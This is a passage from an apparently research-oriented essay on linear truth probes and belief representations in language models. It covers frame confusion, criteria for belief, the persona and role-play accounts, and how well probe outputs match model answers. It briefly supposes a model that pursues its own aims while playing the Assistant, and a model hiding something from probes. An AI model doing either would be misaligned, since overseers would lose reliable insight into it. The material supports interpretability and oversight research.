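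Sample size matters too. With 100 true and 100 false statements in a frame, a probe that scores statements at random would have an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of experiments, so a result of 0.55 could reflect a weak preference for the facts or none at all.

### Missing labels, new frames and copied facts

Every version of this test requires knowing the actual value. That is easy for questions about cups and capitals, but people most want a truth probe for questions they can't answer themselves. The quirky-model results are somewhat encouraging, since probes trained on easy questions recovered three quarters of the gap on hard ones. But the experimenters knew the answers to those hard questions, and the hard questions may be more similar to the easy ones than questions nobody can answer are.

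The test also covers only the frames it includes. With several frames, the score might be

score = β·a + α₁·r₁ + α₂·r₂ + …

where r₁ could stand for a character's belief, r₂ for a persona and so on. Conflicts about Anna determine α₁ and leave the other weights open. The probe that Lampinen and colleagues retrained for opposite day still reversed after a conversation about chakras, which is what we would expect if a different term had become active.

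A detector that flags unfamiliar frames might help. Mallen and colleagues recorded probe scores from all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores for a new question departed from the usual pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, without any examples of Bob's behaviour. The detector did worse on three datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so it wasn't simply detecting his name. Such a detector could warn that a probe is outside the conditions where anyone has tested it, but it couldn't show whether the probe's output is wrong.

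Finally, a probe could pass the first half of the test, on cups, by using information copied from the prompt. A simple program that finds the words "In reality the cup is" and compares the next word with the statement would get every cup right, so the baseline for cups is 100% if we allow such matching. The program would fail on the capital of France, because the prompt mentions only Lyon. A probe that passes on cups but fails on capitals may therefore accurately detect what the text presents as real while telling us little about what the model has learned about the world.

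## Which frame, if any, is the model's own belief

A probe that scores "The cup is blue" as true because Anna thinks so has missed the model's own belief only if the model has one. Most of the experiments so far scored probes against the facts, which works for cups and capital cities because capable models get those right. Where the model may be wrong or nobody knows the answer, we need another way to decide which of the values in its activations, if any, counts as its belief.

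### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein, the philosophers who had found that truth classifiers fail on negated sentences, propose four conditions for belief in a language model. A representation can meet each condition to some degree, and the better it does, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

- Accuracy: it should be right where we expect the model to be right, for example about whether Paris is in France. True beliefs are meant to explain why the model does its tasks well, and a representation that gets easy facts wrong can't explain that.
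- Coherence: its verdicts should fit together and survive rewording. If it marks "A is to the left of B" as true, it should do the same for "B is to the right of A". It should also work for combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: one way of decoding it should work across subjects. A direction that separates true from false statements about numbers but not about cities would fail.
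- Use: the model should rely on it when producing text. Suppose a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If we push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then picks the newspaper, that is evidence of use.

Herrmann and Levinstein warn against relying on accuracy or coherence alone. Many properties, such as being true and easy to check online, match truth on any usable set of test questions. Coherence doesn't rule out the property "true in world w", where w could be imaginary.

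*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested all four conditions with linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that stayed consistent across domains, so uniformity depended on the training data. This fits the finding in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) that error detectors generalise only between tasks that need similar skills. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results support attributing beliefs to language models under some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly defines a belief by what it does.

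A probe that perfectly followed the routed frame would meet the accuracy condition on plain statements. It would also be coherent, because in Anna's frame the cup is blue, isn't red and isn't green. It could easily pass a simple test of use, since the routed value is the one the model is about to report. In the ally-and-rival game, the direction that ranked rival trials backwards moved the model's answers more than the direction that ranked them correctly.

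The remaining condition is uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein specify in a footnote that if the direction of truth flips with the subject matter, the model is using a different decoding schema. A flip between Anna's frame and reality looks like the same kind of failure, but the subject matter is cups in both cases, so a frame-following probe could pass all four conditions as people usually test them. To catch it, we would have to either require the same decoding to work in every frame or include Anna's prompts in the accuracy test, on the grounds that a capable model should still represent the cup as red while answering for her.

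Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be within a conversation, because a model can legitimately learn from its prompt. So a probe's verdict that changes after a long conversation about chakras doesn't automatically fail any of their conditions.

### Default and privileged frames

Reality is the obvious candidate for the model's own frame. Models treat a question that names no viewpoint as one about reality, and most of the attention heads that Zhu and colleagues examined mainly encoded the all-knowing observer's view.

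A frame can be the model's default without being its belief, though. The default frame determines which value the model reports when nothing in the prompt selects another. In the texts about cups, a narrator asserts that "In reality the cup is red." If a later sentence revealed that the narrator was lying, a good reader would treat the red cup much as they treat Anna's blue one. I expect a capable model would do the same. If so, the reality frame in these experiments is the viewpoint of whoever the text presents as most reliable.

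The facts a model learned in training aren't attributed to a narrator in the prompt, but they came from text by millions of authors who disagreed with each other. So it matters how a model trained only to predict this text could develop an internal direction for truth.

### Truth as a clue to the rest of the text

Ravfogel and colleagues propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects one error can then assign a higher probability to further errors. As evidence, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Among events with a definite label, 2.09% had not happened. If these were scattered at random, the probability that two events from one article both had not happened would be 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The observed probability was 0.0009, about twice as high. This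 is a rough measure of falsehood, because an article that correctly reports that something didn't happen would seem to count too.

Their toy world makes the incentive exact. Each training example has four parts, x y x′ y′, such as "capital of France, Paris, nationality of Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both answers are right. Otherwise, both are random picks from a list of |A| possible answers. Suppose the model has memorised the right answers and now has to predict y′. For a very long list, its average loss in bits is

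without knowing which kind of example this is: −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂[(1 − ρ)/|A|]

knowing which kind it is: (1 − ρ) log₂ |A|

difference: −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The model gains this difference by working out from x and y whether the example is reliable. The gain is one bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even the smaller gain was enough for a one-layer model to develop a linear encoding of truth. With 99% true examples, the model memorised the answers within about 1,000 batches, and the encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500. With only true examples, the fully trained model had no such encoding.

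In the simplest version of the model, the encoding works as follows:

1. After reading "capital of France", the model retrieves the answer it has memorised, "Paris".
2. It subtracts the answer that the text actually gives. If the two match, they largely cancel, and the resulting vector is shorter than after a mismatch.
3. A normalisation step rescales every vector to the same length. After a match, this enlarges the part that encodes the next answer, so the model predicts it more confidently.
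4. After a mismatch, the leftovers take up much of the vector, and the prediction is less certain.

The rescaling also makes true and false examples linearly separable, so a probe can read the difference.

Llama-3-8B behaved as the hypothesis predicts. The right answer to a factual statement was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. When the researchers added the difference between the average true and false activations to the model's activations, the right answer generally became more probable, even after false sentences.

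This direction could describe either the world or the current text. The first two steps compare the text with the model's memory, so the signal is at first about the world, or at least about what most of the training text said. But it is useful to the model because it helps predict what the text will say next. In the toy world, the two answers in an example are either both right or both random, so "this statement is true" and "this text is reliable" are the same label. Jayabahu's ally trials had the same kind of ambiguity, but in the probe's training data rather than the model's.

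### Truth as a group of speakers

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model could learn to recognise sources that are usually right. No single source is right about everything, but these sources may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The model could group them as a "truthful persona" and continue a text as that persona would.

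The researchers tested the idea in an invented world of arithmetic. Each operator has two meanings, and they chose at random which one to call true. The true result of op(3, 2) might be 5, by addition, and the false one 1, by subtraction. Every equation starts with the name of the agent who wrote it. In one version, agents A and B nearly always use the true meaning of every operator, while C and D nearly always use the false one. In the other version, each agent is truthful about a different set of operators, so the data still include true answers for every operator, but no agent is truthful about all of them.

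The researchers trained a small model on each version, then trained probes to predict whether the model's next answer would be truthful. They tested the probes on operators left out of the probes' training, and the probes did better when there was a group of truthful agents. The model also extended a truthful agent's habits to an operator it had never seen that agent use, but did so only erratically without such a group.

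The researchers picked the "true" meanings at random, so addition is truer than subtraction in this world only because of who uses it. A direction that separates the two kinds of answer can therefore only describe a group of speakers. If we swapped the labels, C and D would become the truthful group, and the same direction would still work with its sign reversed.

Joshi and colleagues also checked whether their model computes one answer or both. On equations with an unseen operator, linear probes recovered the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false one with 79% to 96%, whichever agent was named. Control probes for an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. The researchers conclude that the model stores both answers and picks one according to the persona it has inferred. This mechanism resembles the slot and router that Steele and colleagues described nearly three years later,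 although Joshi and colleagues' model is a tiny four-layer one.

The evidence from a real model is more indirect. Alpaca is an early chat model based on LLaMA. Fine-tuning it on true answers to TruthfulQA questions raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the share to 10%, and fine-tuning on two ordinary question-answering datasets did not raise it. The training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, so fine-tuning seems to have changed which kind of speaker the model imitates.

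A mistake by a reliable speaker would distinguish the two accounts. Suppose an encyclopedia article that has been right so far says that the capital of France is Lyon. The projection onto a direction for the truth of each statement should drop sharply at that sentence, while the projection onto a direction for the speaker's reliability should drop only a little.

Neither direction alone would reverse a probe's ranking in Anna's frame. A signal for her reliability would shift all scores equally, as the frame marker does. A reversal requires a signal for whether an answer suits the speaker, which combines the speaker's reliability with the truth of the answer. Under both accounts, computing this signal would be useful because it predicts the next word.

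### Role-play and the Assistant

If a model learns truth by learning about speakers, perhaps every assertion it makes belongs to some speaker. Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed this view in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using two metaphors. In the simpler one, a chatbot plays a single character. In the other, it is a superposition of "simulacra", many possible characters that all fit the conversation so far. Under either metaphor, words like "knows" and "thinks" apply to the part being played, and we can use them without ascribing human characteristics to the model itself.

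Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a chatbot's underlying model first learns to simulate many people and characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is mainly what users interact with. They think it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's beliefs, as we discuss those of a character in a novel, but are more doubtful about attributing beliefs to the underlying model.

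Part of their evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which they explain by asking what sort of person would write insecure code unprompted. If the prompts request such code, training on the same examples no longer causes misalignment, because the examples are then weak evidence about the Assistant's character. Models also use the same internal features to represent the Assistant as to represent other characters. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". It is unclear how a truth probe should score those phrases, which suit a human character but not a program.

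Marks and colleagues leave open whether there is any agent besides the Assistant. The model might have its own aims and play the Assistant only as a means to them, or it might run the character as an operating system runs a program, with no aims of its own. If the Assistant is the only agent, its beliefs are the only ones worth looking for. Otherwise, a probe trained on the Assistant's ordinary answers might learn only the character's beliefs, not the model's own.

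The role-play view explains why a probe's output can change with the character, but information about the facts seems to have remained both on opposite day and when models played historical figures. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) studies a related case, in which a model playing a character uses information the character lacks, such as the meaning of speech in a language the character doesn't understand.

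A supporter of the role-play view can reply that authors also know things their characters don't, and that knowing a fact isn't the same as asserting it. I think that's right, but a supporter who says this has conceded most of what a lie detector needs, which is information about the facts that doesn't depend on who is speaking. Whether to call that information the model's belief is then largely a choice of words.

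### Taking the Assistant's answer as the belief

Von Klinski and colleagues' definition of default belief avoids this dispute because it depends only on the ordinary assistant's answers. It is practical only if those answers reflect something stable enough to predict what the model will do.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this without looking at activations. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

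logit P(yes) = c + d · logit(z), with d > 0 and logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]

so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. A player who thinks there is a 40% chance that Ben is the werewolf should act on it if told to act above 33%. The same player should also accept a bet that gains two points if Ben is the werewolf and loses one if he isn't, since 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2.

For highly capable models, one number inferred from some answers predicted the others well, ranking 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. Adding a second number didn't detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable and often changed their decisions when an equivalent choice was presented as a bet. In the best models, asking directly for a probability once gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the other answers combined.

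This supports using the Assistant's answer as a measure of its belief, at least when it has no reason to lie. It doesn't show that the belief belongs to the model rather than to a character. If a model played Anna well, her statements and bets about the cup should also fit a single probability, with blue the more likely answer. Running the same 16 prompts in character would test this.

Even without characters, a model doesn't have one fixed belief about each case. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning it had just produced. A probe applied to one conversation may therefore read a view that the same model wouldn't hold in the next.

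### Is there a better answer behind the output?

Much of the interest in truth probes comes from the hope that a model's activations contain a better answer than the one it gives. A talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, a 2023 paper about disagreements between probes and outputs, describes a common pattern in which a model is about 70% accurate and a probe on its activations about 75%. In a hundred questions, the probe could be right on 15 that the model missed and wrong on 10 that the model got right. That would look more like two imperfect classifiers making different mistakes than like a model that knew the answers to five questions and said something else.

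Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report larger gaps in *Correctness Is a Direction*. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one. They averaged these differences into a single direction and used it to choose answers to new questions. For comparison, they also selected the answer whose wording each model gave the highest probability.

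| | Most probable wording | Direction from 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 44.7% |
| Science questions, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 61.1% |
| Science questions, Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 66.5% |
| TruthfulQA, range over five models | 28.7–39.5% | 72.1–81.2% |

These gains are weak evidence of hidden knowledge because the direction had the benefit of 50 labelled examples and the model had none. The probability of an answer's wording also depends on how common the words are, so it can differ from the option the model would pick if asked to choose. A fairer test would give the model the same 50 examples and let it choose by letter. The direction's advantage was smaller when judging single answers as right or wrong, with an AUROC of 0.693 against 0.578.

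The directions also varied with the task. In two of the models, the directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular to one another, and the science direction didn't work on TruthfulQA. This is evidence against uniformity. Each direction may reflect how correct answers were labeled in one set of data, with no single belief underlying all of them.

Much of the advantage of using activations may disappear against a stronger baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a small model would answer correctly, and compared it with predictions from features of the prompt, including a rough measure of difficulty. The probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher over all questions. Within two narrower groups of questions, it was 3.0 points higher and 2.5 points lower, which is within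 the noise. Joshi and colleagues' probe may likewise have partly picked up on the difficulty of the TruthfulQA questions, although it beat guessing in five of the six largest topics.

On ordinary questions, where a model has no reason to mislead anyone, asking it seems to reveal most of what a probe would. A probe is more useful when the model is playing a part, pleasing a user or hiding something, but in those cases the prompt is also most likely to have selected another viewpoint.
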